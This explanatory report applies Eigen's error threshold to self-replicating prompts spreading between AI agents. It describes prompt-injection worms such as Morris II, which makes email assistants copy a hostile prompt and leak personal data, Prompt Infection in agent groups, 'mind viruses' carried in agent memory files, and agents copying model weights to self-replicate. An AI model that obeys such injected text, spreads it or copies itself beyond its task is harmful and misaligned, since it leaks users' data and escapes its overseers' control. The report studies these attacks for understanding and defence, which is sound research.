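# Eigen's error threshold and the copying of self-replicating prompts

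## What is a self-replicating prompt, and how is it copied?

A self-replicating prompt is a text that leads a language model to produce or store a copy of it where another model will read it. The copies need not be exact, so a prompt that passes through many models can develop a family tree of variants. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that molecules which copy themselves imperfectly can keep only a limited amount of information. The error threshold is the point beyond which selection can no longer preserve that information. Whether anything similar limits prompts depends first on how models, and the software around them, copy the text.

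### Models, agents and memory files

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. It processes text as tokens, which are usually whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It writes its answer one token at a time, usually choosing among likely candidates with some randomness. The prompt is the input it responds to. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses "context" for the whole sequence of tokens that a model receives in one run, and "context window" for the hard limit on its length. The model keeps nothing between runs, so the software has to put any earlier information that the next run needs back into the context.

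An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act. Agents can, for example, create files, take actions on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, all with little or no human oversight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Because sessions end and context windows fill up, many agents keep notes in memory files. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a system in which Claude models create, read and edit files that are stored outside the context window and persist across conversations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts every session with a fresh context, into which the software loads the agent's earlier notes. According to Anthropic, Claude treats these notes as context, not as enforced settings. So text in a memory file has influence only if a model reads it and follows it.

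### One hop

For example, agents A, B and C help run an office, and A has a harmless note that reads, "The office ferns need water on Tuesdays. Please pass this note on."

1. A sends B a message that contains the note. B's software places the message in B's context, and B's model reads it.
2. B adopts the note, meaning that its model treats the request as something to act on. It could also have ignored the note or reported it to a person.
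3. B writes the note into its memory file. The session ends and the context disappears, but the file remains.
4. In the next session the software loads the file, and B's model reads the note again. While writing to C about a room booking, B adds the note to the message.
5. C's software places that message in C's context, and C's model reads it.

B is a host, and C may become one. The passage of the note from B to C is a hop, which counts as one generation. The note and all its descendants form a lineage. The sentence about ferns is cargo because it doesn't help the note spread, whereas the request to pass it on does. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built chains like this, in which agents met briefly, exchanged messages and lost their contexts between sessions. Their "mind virus" is an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

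B's model wrote the note out twice in one hop, once to the file and once in the message. If each copy were correct 95% of the time, both would be correct only about 90% of the time (own calculation, with invented figures). When a long session fills the context window, many agents have a model summarise the earlier turns and then continue from the summary. This practice, called compaction and studied in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), can add a copying step that isn't visible in the messages. If B's session had been compacted before B stored the note, only the summary's version would have survived.

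A self-replicating prompt is copied as text, and the models that read it stay where they are. Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its answers. In the experiments of *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents transferred a model's weight files to another machine, where the replica then answered requests. *From Text to Life* (2024) distinguishes more generally between a system copying itself or its components and a system copying patterns among its outputs. A model that trains an offspring is a further case, because training produces new weights. A self-replicating prompt requires neither copying weights nor training a new model. It uses whatever model reads it, and a lineage may pass through models from several companies.

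### Three ways of copying

The simplest way to copy a self-replicating prompt is with software that stores or forwards text, such as a mail program, a database or a chat system. The copy matches the original character for character. Software can cut a long text short or fail to find it later, but it does not reword it. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that in attacks that spread through shared memory, the architecture stores the text verbatim, so no agent has to be persuaded to copy it.

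In verbatim reproduction, the model writes the text out word for word, often because the text contains an instruction to do so. Mistakes are possible because the model generates every token anew, even though the original is in its context. At each token there is some chance, perhaps a very small one, that it drops a word, corrects a spelling or tidies the punctuation. Some adversarial strings compel a model to reproduce them as soon as they enter its context. These strings copy well, but Papadopoulos and colleagues note that they leave the agent unable to do anything else.

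Restating is a looser way of copying, because the model passes on its interpretation of the text. B's memory file might read "Ferns: water Tuesdays." That note is useful to someone who looks after ferns, but it ends the lineage because it omits the request to pass it on. If B had written "Ferns: water Tuesdays, tell the others", the lineage would have continued, even though every word of the original would have moved or disappeared.

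The model introduces copying errors only in verbatim reproduction and restating, because only then does it generate the new copy. Real systems mix these ways of copying, however, and a single hop may involve software copying at one step and restating at the next. If software keeps a clean copy that the model starts from each time, a lineage can look more stable than its hosts are.

### Prompts that spread between applications

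The best-known demonstration is Morris II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, aimed it at email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant ones and adds them to the model's prompt. The software files an incoming email that contains the self-replicating prompt. When the user later asks for a draft, the software retrieves the email as background, and the model writes the prompt into the draft together with personal data from other emails. The recipient's assistant then files that email. The user never has to click on anything, because the software and the model alternate in copying the prompt, with the model reproducing it verbatim.

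The experiments simulated the mailboxes of 20 employees, each with 100 emails from the Enron archive, a public collection of one company's correspondence. When the software supplied 20 emails as background, retrieval, copying and data theft all succeeded about 20 percent of the time, both for replies and for expanded drafts. Cohen and colleagues interpreted this as one new infection for every five emails.

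The January 2025 revision of the paper also followed the prompt along chains of 20 hops, assuming that the software retrieved it each time. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, copying and data theft both succeeded more than 90 percent of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how many emails the model had to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100 percent throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 64 percent. A copy counted only if it was identical to the original string, but a slightly altered prompt may work just as well, so these figures are a lower bound on the share of working copies.

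If the risk were the same at every hop, a chain that ends at 40 percent after 20 hops would have dropped to about 60 percent by the eleventh (own calculation), but these chains were still above 90 percent. Cohen and colleagues attribute the late fall to the randomness of the model's output, but randomness alone would act from the first hop. Another possible explanation is that the email grows as each host adds its own data, so later hosts have more to copy. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

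Prompt Infection, also from 2024, moved the idea from email to groups of cooperating agents. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), a self-replicating version did better than a non-replicating one in most groups, and spread faster where all agents shared one message history. In decentralised networks, the number of infected agents followed a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens as uninfected agents run out. Labelling each message with its origin, combined with other defences, reduced the spread significantly.

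These were laboratory systems, but the conditions they assume now exist outside the lab. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in 2026, one agent's output routinely becomes another's input. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injections there in the first 72 hours. A prompt injection is text written so that a model treats it as instructions. The count does not show how many also instructed the model to copy them.

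### Self-replicating texts without an author

Self-replicating prompts can appear without anyone designing them. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when models respond only to their own output or to one another's. In the simplest set-up, the "monologue", a model received a starting text, and each answer became its next input. The models were small, with half a billion parameters in Qwen 1.5, 1.1 billion in TinyDolphin and 7 billion in Mistral. A run counted as self-replicating once the same text had come back at least four times at regular intervals.

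Qwen reached that state after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after 21, while Mistral took 191 steps on average. The texts that took over were mostly pleasantries. TinyDolphin, starting from random characters, ended up thanking itself for its willingness to help and offering more help in return. That is a sensible reply to an offer of help, so it prompts another one. The published transcripts are hand-picked, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how typical each ending is.

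Whether a prompt has copied itself depends on what counts as the same text. Stenzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of sameness: identical tokens, identical embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text), and equivalent meaning. Mistral's answers kept their meaning from step to step, but "essential" became "vital" and "We must continue" became "Let's continue", so they were copies by the third standard but not the first. Stenzel and colleagues suspect that training for helpful conversation pushes the models to rephrase slightly. In a second set-up, Qwen and TinyDolphin took turns rewriting a "soup" of five texts, which settled at about two characters apart. TinyDolphin always put a space in front, and Qwen always removed the trailing space and added a line break. Counting those characters as errors would give a mutation at every hop, but none of these mutations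 would affect the spread.

The effect also appears in other models. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other starting from a variety of seed sentences, and many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, with no instructions or shared memory to cause it. The replies were at most 50 tokens long, so it is unclear how longer ones would behave.

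### What a lineage needs in order to evolve

Copying alone is not enough for evolution. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in that success. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for a cultural one, so the conditions don't exclude texts. The copying doesn't have to be exact either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* records the objection that evolutionary change requires only similarity across generations, and on that view a lineage of restated notes can also evolve.

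Variation is common when models write the copies. A lineage that only software forwards has no variation, so it cannot adapt, however widely it spreads. Variants can also differ in how well they spread. When Cohen and colleagues changed only the harmless opening paragraph of their email, the rate at which the software retrieved it rose from 19.5 to 77.1 percent in one comparison.

Inheritance is the condition that self-replicating prompts may not meet. The scoring for Morris II checked whether the working parts of the prompt were copied intact, but not the opening paragraph, so an email that succeeded because of its opening might have left copies without it. In the experiments of Stenzel and colleagues, a soup that began with the Declaration of Human Rights in several languages lost every language but English, because TinyDolphin always answered in English. After more than 900 messages, the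 models were discussing faulty web-page code. The final text reflected the models' habits much more than the texts it descended from. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect when models paraphrased a text repeatedly. Once a lineage settles into a stable form, its copies closely resemble their parents, but the differences between starting texts fade along the way, leaving selection little to act on.

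According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samir Okasha points out that a population may not respond to selection even if some parents leave more offspring than others and offspring on the whole resemble their parents. This can happen when the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring resemble them least. Among prompts, a catchy note that every host retells in its own words could reach far more readers than a dull one that hosts copy exactly, yet leave no descendant as catchy as itself.

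## What does Eigen's error threshold say?

When models restate a text, the copies often lose what made it spread. Eigen's theory gives the minimum accuracy of copying needed to preserve it. He worked on molecules, but his argument requires only sequences of units, some chance of miscopying each unit, and differences in how fast the sequences multiply.

### The problem Eigen started from

In his 1971 paper *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, Eigen took up a chicken-and-egg question about the origin of life. In living cells, nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) store the instructions for making proteins, and proteins copy the nucleic acids, so neither seems able to come first. Eigen noted that "first" here usually refers to cause more than time, and that one could replace "protein" and "nucleic acid" with "function" and "information".

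To understand what came before the living cell, Eigen studied large molecules that copy themselves with errors and compete with one another. Selection thins out the faulty copies because they multiply more slowly, but it cannot keep up if errors arise too fast.

### The two-class model

Eigen's full model tracks every possible sequence, which becomes impossible as sequences get longer. RNA has four letters, so a strand only 25 letters long has about a million billion possible sequences. A simpler version has two classes. The master sequence multiplies fastest, and all other sequences are mutants that multiply at the same slower rate. Theorists call this a single-peak fitness landscape, because a plot of how fast each sequence multiplies would have one peak and be flat everywhere else.

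The result follows in four steps.

1. Let x be the master sequence's share of the population. In each generation a mutant leaves one copy and a master sequence leaves σ copies, where σ is the selective advantage.
2. A fraction Q of the master's copies are exact, and the rest join the mutants. Mutants never turn back into the master sequence, because an error would have to strike exactly the wrong unit and put the right letter back.
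3. The next generation therefore contains σQx master sequences out of a total of σx + (1 − x), which is the same as 1 + (σ − 1)x. The master's new share is σQx / (1 + (σ − 1)x).
4. The population is in balance when the new share equals the old one. That requires 1 + (σ − 1)x = σQ, which gives x = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1).

This share is above zero only if σQ is greater than 1. When the master sequence is rare, nearly all sequences are mutants that leave one copy each, while each master leaves σQ exact copies. If σQ is 1.1, the master's share grows by about 10 percent per generation until it reaches the balance. If σQ is 0.9, the share shrinks by about 10 percent per generation toward zero. The error threshold is σQ = 1. Schuster and Fontana, in *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, derive the same share from equations in continuous time.

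The limit on length comes from how Q depends on L, the number of units. Suppose each unit has the same chance u of coming out wrong, whatever happens to its neighbours. A copy is then exact with probability Q = (1 − u)^L, and the master sequence persists only if σ(1 − u)^L is greater than 1. For small u, the logarithm of 1 − u is very close to −u. Taking logarithms on both sides therefore gives

L < ln σ / u.

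This derivation takes shortcuts, but fuller calculations agree with it. In *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) considered sequences of 100 units with a tenfold advantage, for which the simplified derivation gives a critical error rate of about 0.0227 per unit. They also solved the model numerically with mutations in both directions, and the master sequence lost its dominance very close to that value. According to Vishnoi (2013), in *Making Evolution Rigorous*, Eigen and his co-workers had argued only heuristically for a low threshold, even on the single-peak landscape. Vishnoi proved that a threshold exists on that landscape and on landscapes with a limited number of fitter sequences, at an error rate that falls roughly in proportion to 1/L.

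### A worked example

In this report's own example, with invented figures, a text of 200 units is copied with an error rate of 0.005 per unit. A copy contains one error on average, but some copies contain two or three and others none. The error-free fraction, Q, is 0.995^200, or about 0.37, so the master sequence must multiply more than 1/0.37, or about 2.7, times as fast as its mutants to persist.

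With σ = 3 the master sequence barely persists, at 5 percent of the population. With σ = 2 it disappears. If the whole population starts as master sequences, their share falls to 37 percent after one generation, 12 percent after three and 1 percent after ten. The longest text that selection could maintain at σ = 2 is ln 2 / 0.005, or about 139 units.

The table gives the master sequence's share at balance for the same error rate and several lengths (own calculations).

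| Length L | Fidelity Q | Share with σ = 2 | Share with σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 56% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 21% | 56% |
| 200 | 0.37 | lost | 30% |
| 300 | 0.22 | lost | 14% |
| 400 | 0.13 | lost | 4% |
| 500 | 0.08 | lost | lost |

The master's share shrinks gradually and is already small before the threshold, although the word "threshold" suggests a sudden collapse. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, make the same point about "error catastrophe", the usual name for crossing the threshold. With σ = 10 the cap is about 460 units. If a text is 400 units long, 96 percent of the copies in circulation would still contain errors, and someone who looked at a handful of them could easily conclude that the original had gone.

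### Why accuracy counts for more than advantage

Each additional unit multiplies Q by another factor of 1 − u, while the advantage σ multiplies the number of copies only once per generation. Doubling σ therefore adds a fixed amount to the cap, ln 2 / u, whether σ rises from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. At an error rate of 0.005, that amount is 139 units. Halving the error rate, in contrast, doubles the cap.

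To maintain a text ten times as long, one could keep the advantage σ at 2 and cut the error rate tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.0005, or keep the error rate at 0.005 and raise σ to 1,024 (own calculation). *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* gives the general rule that, at a fixed error rate, the advantage has to grow exponentially with the length.

This makes it easier to estimate a cap from poor data. Mistaking an advantage of 10 for one of 5 lowers the estimated cap in the example from about 460 to about 320 units, whereas a twofold mistake about the error rate would halve or double it. But when σ is close to 1, the logarithm is steep, and raising the advantage from 1.1 to 1.2 nearly doubles the cap, from 19 to 36 units (own calculations).

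### The cloud around the master sequence

Even well below the threshold, errors keep creating mutants and the mutants keep multiplying, so the population settles into a stable mixture of the master sequence and its close relatives. Eigen and Peter Schuster later named this mixture a quasispecies. Wilke (2005) notes in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* that the term does not appear in the 1971 paper.

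In the example with σ = 10 and 200 units, the master sequence makes up 30 percent of the population. Sequences with one error make up about 33 percent and those with two errors about 20 percent (own calculation). Most members are therefore not the master sequence. But the one-error mutants are spread over 200 positions, so each of them is rare. Taking the most common unit at each position across many copies would still recover the master sequence. According to *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, this works on the single-peak landscape all the way up to the threshold.

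The mutants affect which sequence wins. If most of a sequence's mutants multiply nearly as well as it does, errors do it little harm. It can therefore displace a faster sequence whose mutants multiply poorly. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because the winning sequence and most of its mutants multiply at similar rates. *Viral quasispecies* credits the theory with introducing the idea that selection can act on the ensemble of mutants.

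Some evidence for such clouds comes from viruses. In an experiment that Bull and colleagues review, Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit specimen of a bacterial virus and let it multiply under the same conditions as before. The fitness of its descendants fell back to the level of the original culture, as one would expect if the specimen had been a rare, fit member of a cloud that then formed again around it. Wilke was more cautious about RNA viruses in general. In 2005 he knew of no experiment that unequivocally showed mutants shaping the outcome in this way.

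Experiments with computer programs gave a clearer result. Wilke describes work by Comas and colleagues on digital organisms, small self-copying programs of 54 to 272 instructions that mutate and compete. At high mutation rates, the flatter strain consistently beat the fitter one, even in populations of only 250. These programs are closer to self-replicating prompts than viruses are, although a mechanical copier with a fixed error rate reproduces them.

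### Eigen's paradox

Accurate copying of long genomes depends on enzymes, but a genome must be long to encode an enzyme. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, describe a paradox in which the first self-replicating molecules, at prebiotic error rates, could not have been long enough to encode the functions needed to copy them more accurately. Estimates put the length limit for copying without enzymes at about 100 units, the figure the formula gives for an error rate of 1 percent and an advantage of about 2.7.

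One proposed way around the limit is the hypercycle, a ring of short replicators that help copy one another. Another proposal is that the limit is less strict than it first appeared. Bull and colleagues cite an estimate that a hypothetical RNA organism could have a substantially longer genome and still avoid the error catastrophe, partly because many changes to working RNA molecules are neutral. The limit still seems to matter for RNA viruses, which, according to Schuster and Fontana, copy themselves with an accuracy close to the critical value.

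The circular part of the paradox doesn't apply to a self-replicating prompt. The first molecules had to carry the instructions for their own copier, but any model that reads a prompt is already a complete copier, so even a short prompt can be copied accurately. The prompt's length is still limited, and the limit depends on the model's error rate, which the prompt may influence.

### Losing the master sequence, dying out and decaying by chance

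The two-class model tracks each class's share of the population, not the population's size. Past the threshold, the master sequence's share goes to zero, but the population may be thriving, so Bratus and colleagues put "extinction" in quotation marks when they describe the master sequence's fate.

Bull and colleagues illustrate the difference with a master type that leaves three offspring per generation and a mutant type that leaves two. The master loses twice as large a fraction of its offspring to errors. This pair reaches its error threshold when the master loses half of its offspring and the mutant loses a quarter, because each then leaves 1.5 faithful offspring. Beyond that threshold, the mutant takes over and the population keeps growing without the master. The mutant's own harmful errors are fatal in this model, so the population dies out once the mutant loses more than half of its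 offspring (calculated from their figures).

Tejero and colleagues also treat the error catastrophe as a case of survival of the flattest, in which the mutants outcompete the master sequence by ordinary natural selection because errors harm them less. Textbook accounts often describe the threshold instead as the point where mutation overpowers selection, or where selection stops working. The algebra of the two-class model supports Tejero and colleagues. The mutants as a group have an advantage of 1/(σQ) − 1 over the master sequence, which is negative below the threshold, zero at it and positive beyond it. In the worked example with σ = 2, their advantage is 36 percent. Under either description, the master sequence's information is lost.

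Extinction depends on absolute numbers. In an invented example, a master sequence leaves 1.5 copies per generation and its mutants leave 0.5, so σ is 3 and the error threshold is at Q = 0.33. But once Q falls below 0.67, each master sequence leaves fewer than one exact copy, and the mutants cannot keep up their own numbers, so the whole lineage dies out while σQ is still about 2. Bull and colleagues stress that either threshold can come first, because the error threshold depends on how the types compare and the extinction threshold on how many copies each one leaves.

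Confusing the two matters in medicine. Drugs such as ribavirin can raise the mutation rate of some RNA viruses until the infection collapses, and researchers have often explained this collapse as an error catastrophe. In 2005, Bull and colleagues argued that it is an extinction instead. Wilke argued the same that year and warned that the mistake could lead to poor treatment decisions.

A lineage can also lose its best version by chance. In the example with σ = 3 and 200 units, the master sequence persists at 5 percent of the population. With 20 members, the chance that a given generation contains no exact copy is about 36 percent. With 100 members, it is about 0.6 percent (own calculations, treating each generation as a random draw). Without back mutation, the loss is permanent, and the next-best version can then be lost the same way. Biologists call this repeated, irreversible loss Muller's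 ratchet.

The ratchet can operate even when the mutation rate is below the error threshold. Wilke distinguishes the two by the fact that the ratchet disappears in an infinitely large population, while the error threshold remains. If a population also shrinks as its members become less fit, the losses speed up, which can lead to what geneticists call mutational meltdown. Observers of a short chain of agents, each passing a note to the next, would have trouble telling chance decay from a crossed threshold.

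### What the formula assumes

The cap ln σ / u assumes a single fitness peak, errors that occur independently in each unit, a very large population, exponential growth, and mutants that survive to compete. It also ignores back mutation.

The single peak matters most, because without it there may be no sharp threshold. On an additive landscape, each error lowers the growth rate by the same amount, and *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) shows that the sharp transition disappears in that case. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* describes a similar landscape, on which average fitness falls and the population loses its structure gradually as the error rate rises. Bratus and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the formula that maximum length is always inversely proportional to the error rate.

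Other landscapes have several thresholds. Bull and colleagues modelled sequences of 40 units on a landscape shaped like a staircase. As the error rate rose, the population dropped from one step to another and skipped a step that was too narrow to hold it. Rugged landscapes, where the effect of one change depends on others, have many peaks separated by valleys. *Error Thresholds in Presence of Epistatic Interactions* (Herrera-Martí, 2025) presents numerical evidence of a similar transition from high to low average fitness on these landscapes.

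Because fitness landscapes have so many shapes, researchers do not agree on what to call a threshold. Tejero and colleagues list four things that may change abruptly: the average fitness, the presence of the fittest sequence, the response of fitness to further errors, and some visible trait of the population. On Eigen's landscape all four change at the same error rate, but on other landscapes they may not. A report that a population has "crossed the error threshold" therefore needs to specify which of the four the researchers measured.

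Only the formula Q = (1 − u)^L assumes that errors are independent. The condition σQ > 1 applies to any pattern of errors if Q is measured directly. The pattern can still change the cap a great deal. In the worked example, copies have one error on average and 37 percent are exact. If the same number of errors came in bursts of five, about 82 percent of copies would be exact, and the master sequence would need an advantage of only 1.22 (own calculation). An error rate that rises with the length of the text makes the cap stricter. Estimating Q from an average error rate is therefore risky when the copier is a language model, since one misreading can spoil a whole sentence.

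A finite population blurs the threshold and adds Muller's ratchet, but the theory does not require an astronomically large population. By Bull and colleagues' rule of thumb, a population behaves much like an infinite one if its size times the mutation rate is much greater than one. Finite size matters more past the threshold. In the infinite model, all sequences end up equally common there. A real population has far fewer members than there are possible sequences, so it wanders from one set of variants to another, as Schuster and Fontana explain.

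Bull and colleagues show that if mutants can revert to the fittest type at any rate at all, that type never quite vanishes and there is strictly no threshold. This back mutation makes little practical difference for long sequences. In the worked example, with RNA's four letters, a copy with one error has about a 0.06 percent chance of producing the original, and a copy with three errors has about two chances in a billion (own calculation). Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi, in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, reply to a reviewer that back mutation alone does not solve the problem, because its effect decreases exponentially with length. The assumption that back mutation is negligible is weaker for text, since a model can correct a misspelt word far more often than chance would.

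The same study addresses exponential growth, which breaks down when RNA strands stick to their own copies, because neither strand can serve as a template until they separate. Growth per copy then slows as a type becomes common. In the classic "parabolic" case, a type's total growth is proportional to the square root of its abundance, so a type that is a hundred times rarer grows ten times faster per copy. The master sequence therefore no longer needs σQ > 1 to recover from low numbers. Paczkó and colleagues simulated strands of ten units in populations of about 1,000 to 100,000 and found that sequences could persist at error rates above the usual threshold. One reviewer read the work as showing no threshold except at zero fidelity, but Paczkó and colleagues gave a more guarded reply and still regard high mutation rates as a major limit on how many types such a population can maintain.

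Slower growth does not always relax the threshold. For example, the shortage of uninfected agents that slowed Prompt Infection holds back every variant in the same proportion. This leaves σ, and therefore the threshold, unchanged. The threshold would relax only if a rare variant had some benefit from being rare, such as reaching agents that have learned to ignore the common one.

The longest dispute concerns mutants that cannot reproduce. Wilke pointed out that every mutant on the single-peak landscape multiplies at a positive rate, and that past the threshold mutants displace the peak sequence because there are so many of them. Real organisms have lethal mutations, and dead mutants do not compete, so some members of an infinite population would always remain on the peak. Wilke concluded from a proof by Wagner and Krall that an error threshold cannot occur where there are lethal mutants,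 and that it therefore has little relevance to viruses.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof assumed genotypes arranged in a single chain, each able to mutate only into its neighbour. Real sequences can change at any of their units, and at several at once. When they scattered lethal sequences evenly among all possible sequences, the threshold remained unless almost every mutant was lethal. For a sequence of 200 two-letter units that multiplies twice as fast as its one-error mutants, the threshold would disappear only if fewer than about two of the 200 one-error mutants were viable (calculated from their condition). High lethality even created a sharp threshold in a landscape where errors multiply each other's effects, which otherwise has none.

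Wilke's broader point still holds despite the reply, because lethal mutants do weaken the competition. Suppose only a tenth of the miscopied texts in the worked example can spread (own calculation, with invented figures). A surviving mutant then leaves 0.37 faithful copies and about 0.06 altered copies that still work, or 0.43 in total instead of 1. The master sequence needs an advantage of only about 1.2 over such mutants, instead of 2.7. But 63 percent of its own copies still contain an error, and few of those can spread. The figure of 2.7 is now an extinction threshold, because the master sequence must leave more than 2.7 copies per generation to keep up its numbers, whatever its rivals do.

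Prompts have lethal mutations too, such as the one that removed the office note's request to be passed on. Other changes to that note would have made it less appealing without stopping it. Takeuchi and Hogeweg observe that if losing certain units is always fatal, one can set those units aside and treat the rest of the sequence as if no mutant were lethal. For the note, the length L in the error threshold therefore covers only the wording that makes the note spread better. The request to pass it on counts towards the extinction threshold, because copies without it are not passed on.

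## What are the length, error rate and advantage of a prompt?

Eigen's condition needs three numbers, which are easier to define for an RNA strand than for a prompt. An enzyme copies RNA one letter at a time, so the letter is the obvious unit for both the length L and the error rate u. A language model writes tokens, but the next host may respond only to what those tokens mean, so the token may be the wrong unit for a prompt. The selective advantage σ is also hard to define, because the same prompt can do well with one host and badly with the next.

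### Tokens, instructions or meaning

Suppose the note about the office ferns has grown to 400 tokens and eight instructions. Six are about looking after the ferns, one is to keep the note, and one is to pass it on. A copy with any of the eight missing or garbled spreads more slowly, because agents prefer to share complete notes. Even a copy without the instruction to pass it on still spreads, because a few agents share useful notes unasked.

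A careful host copies the note word for word and gets one token in 500 wrong, while a retelling host passes on the content in its own words. The table shows the chance Q that each host produces a good copy, depending on what has to survive (own calculations, with invented error rates).

| Unit | Length L | Careful host: u | Careful host: Q | Retelling host: u | Retelling host: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
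| Token | 400 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.4 | practically 0 |
| Instruction | 8 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Meaning of the whole note | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

With the careful host, the exact wording persists only if the note spreads more than 2.2 times as fast as its faulty copies, but the set of instructions persists with an advantage of 1.09. With the retelling host, no advantage could preserve the wording, but an advantage of just over 1.5 preserves the instructions.

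Counting in larger units does not by itself make copying more reliable. An instruction of 50 tokens has about 50 times as many chances to go wrong as a single token, so L falls by a factor of 50 while u rises by about the same factor. The gain in the second row comes from ignoring errors that leave an instruction's meaning intact. The careful host gets at least one token wrong in about 10 percent of instructions, and the table assumes that only a tenth of those errors matter.

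When the whole meaning of a note is the unit, L is 1 however long the note is, so the formula for the cap is of little use. Length affects u instead, because a longer note gives a host more to misunderstand. Instructions are therefore a more useful unit for a text that hosts restate, and tokens are more useful for one that works only in its exact wording.

Counting errors per token is also difficult because copying can change a prompt's length. Eigen's sequences all have the same length, so each position in a copy corresponds to one in the original. If a host adds "Hi all" at the top of a prompt, every later token shifts, and a position-by-position comparison would show errors almost everywhere. Anyone who measures u per token therefore has to align the two texts first and count insertions and deletions as separate kinds of error.

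Biologists have faced a similar choice. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) connects the error threshold to the biologist George Williams's definition of a gene as, roughly, any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours faster than the information changes by itself. By that standard, a single instruction can be a hereditary unit among retelling hosts because it survives a hop 95 percent of the time, but the exact wording of the fern note is not one because it is lost after one hop.

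Experimenters make this choice when they decide what to score. Cohen and colleagues counted only identical strings as copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues used several looser rules. In their team of coding agents, a judge model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the ideology, counted as infection. In most of their chains, an agent's files had to reflect the content substantially and contain directives likely to make the agent spread it. To see whether a belief would mutate, they dropped the content requirement. The same file could count as a good copy under the last rule and a failure under the others, so fidelities from different experiments are not directly comparable.

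### Harmless changes

Biologists call a change neutral if it does not affect how well its carrier reproduces. Neutral changes are common in RNA because much of a strand's function depends on the shape it folds into, and many sequences fold into the same shape. Schuster and Fontana conclude that a population has to preserve a shape but not a particular sequence. The phenotypic error threshold is the error rate beyond which selection can no longer maintain the working type, whichever sequences produce it.

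Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, derived a formula for it. Let λ be the share of single errors that are harmless. Each unit then suffers a harmful error with probability u(1 − λ). If errors do not influence one another, a copy of L units still works with probability (1 − u(1 − λ))^L. Putting this in place of Q in the condition σQ > 1 and taking logarithms as before gives, for small error rates,

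L < ln σ / (u(1 − λ)).

The cap doubles if half of all errors are harmless and rises tenfold if nine tenths are. At σ = 2, the tenfold rise takes the careful host's cap from about 350 tokens to about 3,500 (own calculation).

To test the formula, Takeuchi and colleagues simulated 10,000 RNA strands of 76 letters. Strands that folded into the cloverleaf shape of a particular yeast molecule multiplied ten times as fast as the others. The formula predicted a threshold error rate of 0.05, and the simulated population lost the shape between 0.045 and 0.048. Without neutral changes, the threshold would have been about 0.03 (own calculation). During the simulation, λ also rose from 0.31 to about 0.40 as the population moved towards sequences that tolerate errors better.

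An earlier formula by Reidys and colleagues allows many more errors. It gives every faulty copy the same chance λ of working, however many errors it contains, so the share of working copies is Q + λ(1 − Q). That share never falls below λ, so if λ exceeds 1/σ, the threshold disappears and the lineage could survive even if every copy had errors. Takeuchi and colleagues object that this holds only if working sequences are scattered evenly among all possible ones, or if errors are so rare that a faulty copy usually has just one. Near the threshold in their simulation, a copy had 3.8 errors on average. With λ at 0.4, a copy with four errors has a 40 percent chance of working under the earlier formula, but less than a 3 percent chance if λ applies to each error separately.

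The objection is convincing for RNA, but a host that restates a text fits the earlier formula much better. The retelling host changes about 160 of the note's 400 tokens. If each change independently had a 90 percent chance of being harmless, only about one restatement in 20 million would still work (own calculation), yet people routinely restate notes successfully. A writer who restates a note chooses the new words together to express the same content, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the content survived. It therefore makes more sense here to measure the share of restatements that still work than to calculate it token by token.

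Even for RNA, researchers disagree about how much neutral changes raise the tolerable error rate. In *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) found that counting neutral changes raised it from 0.033 to 0.053 for one ribozyme (an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme) and from 0.042 to 0.144 for another. They also calculated thresholds for all 65,536 two-letter sequences of 16 units and found that the share of harmless single errors predicted them well. By contrast, *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* puts the effect at only a few percent, even in a model where some multiple errors are harmless. The gain evidently depends on how far harmless changes extend around the master sequence, and nobody can infer that for a prompt from results on RNA.

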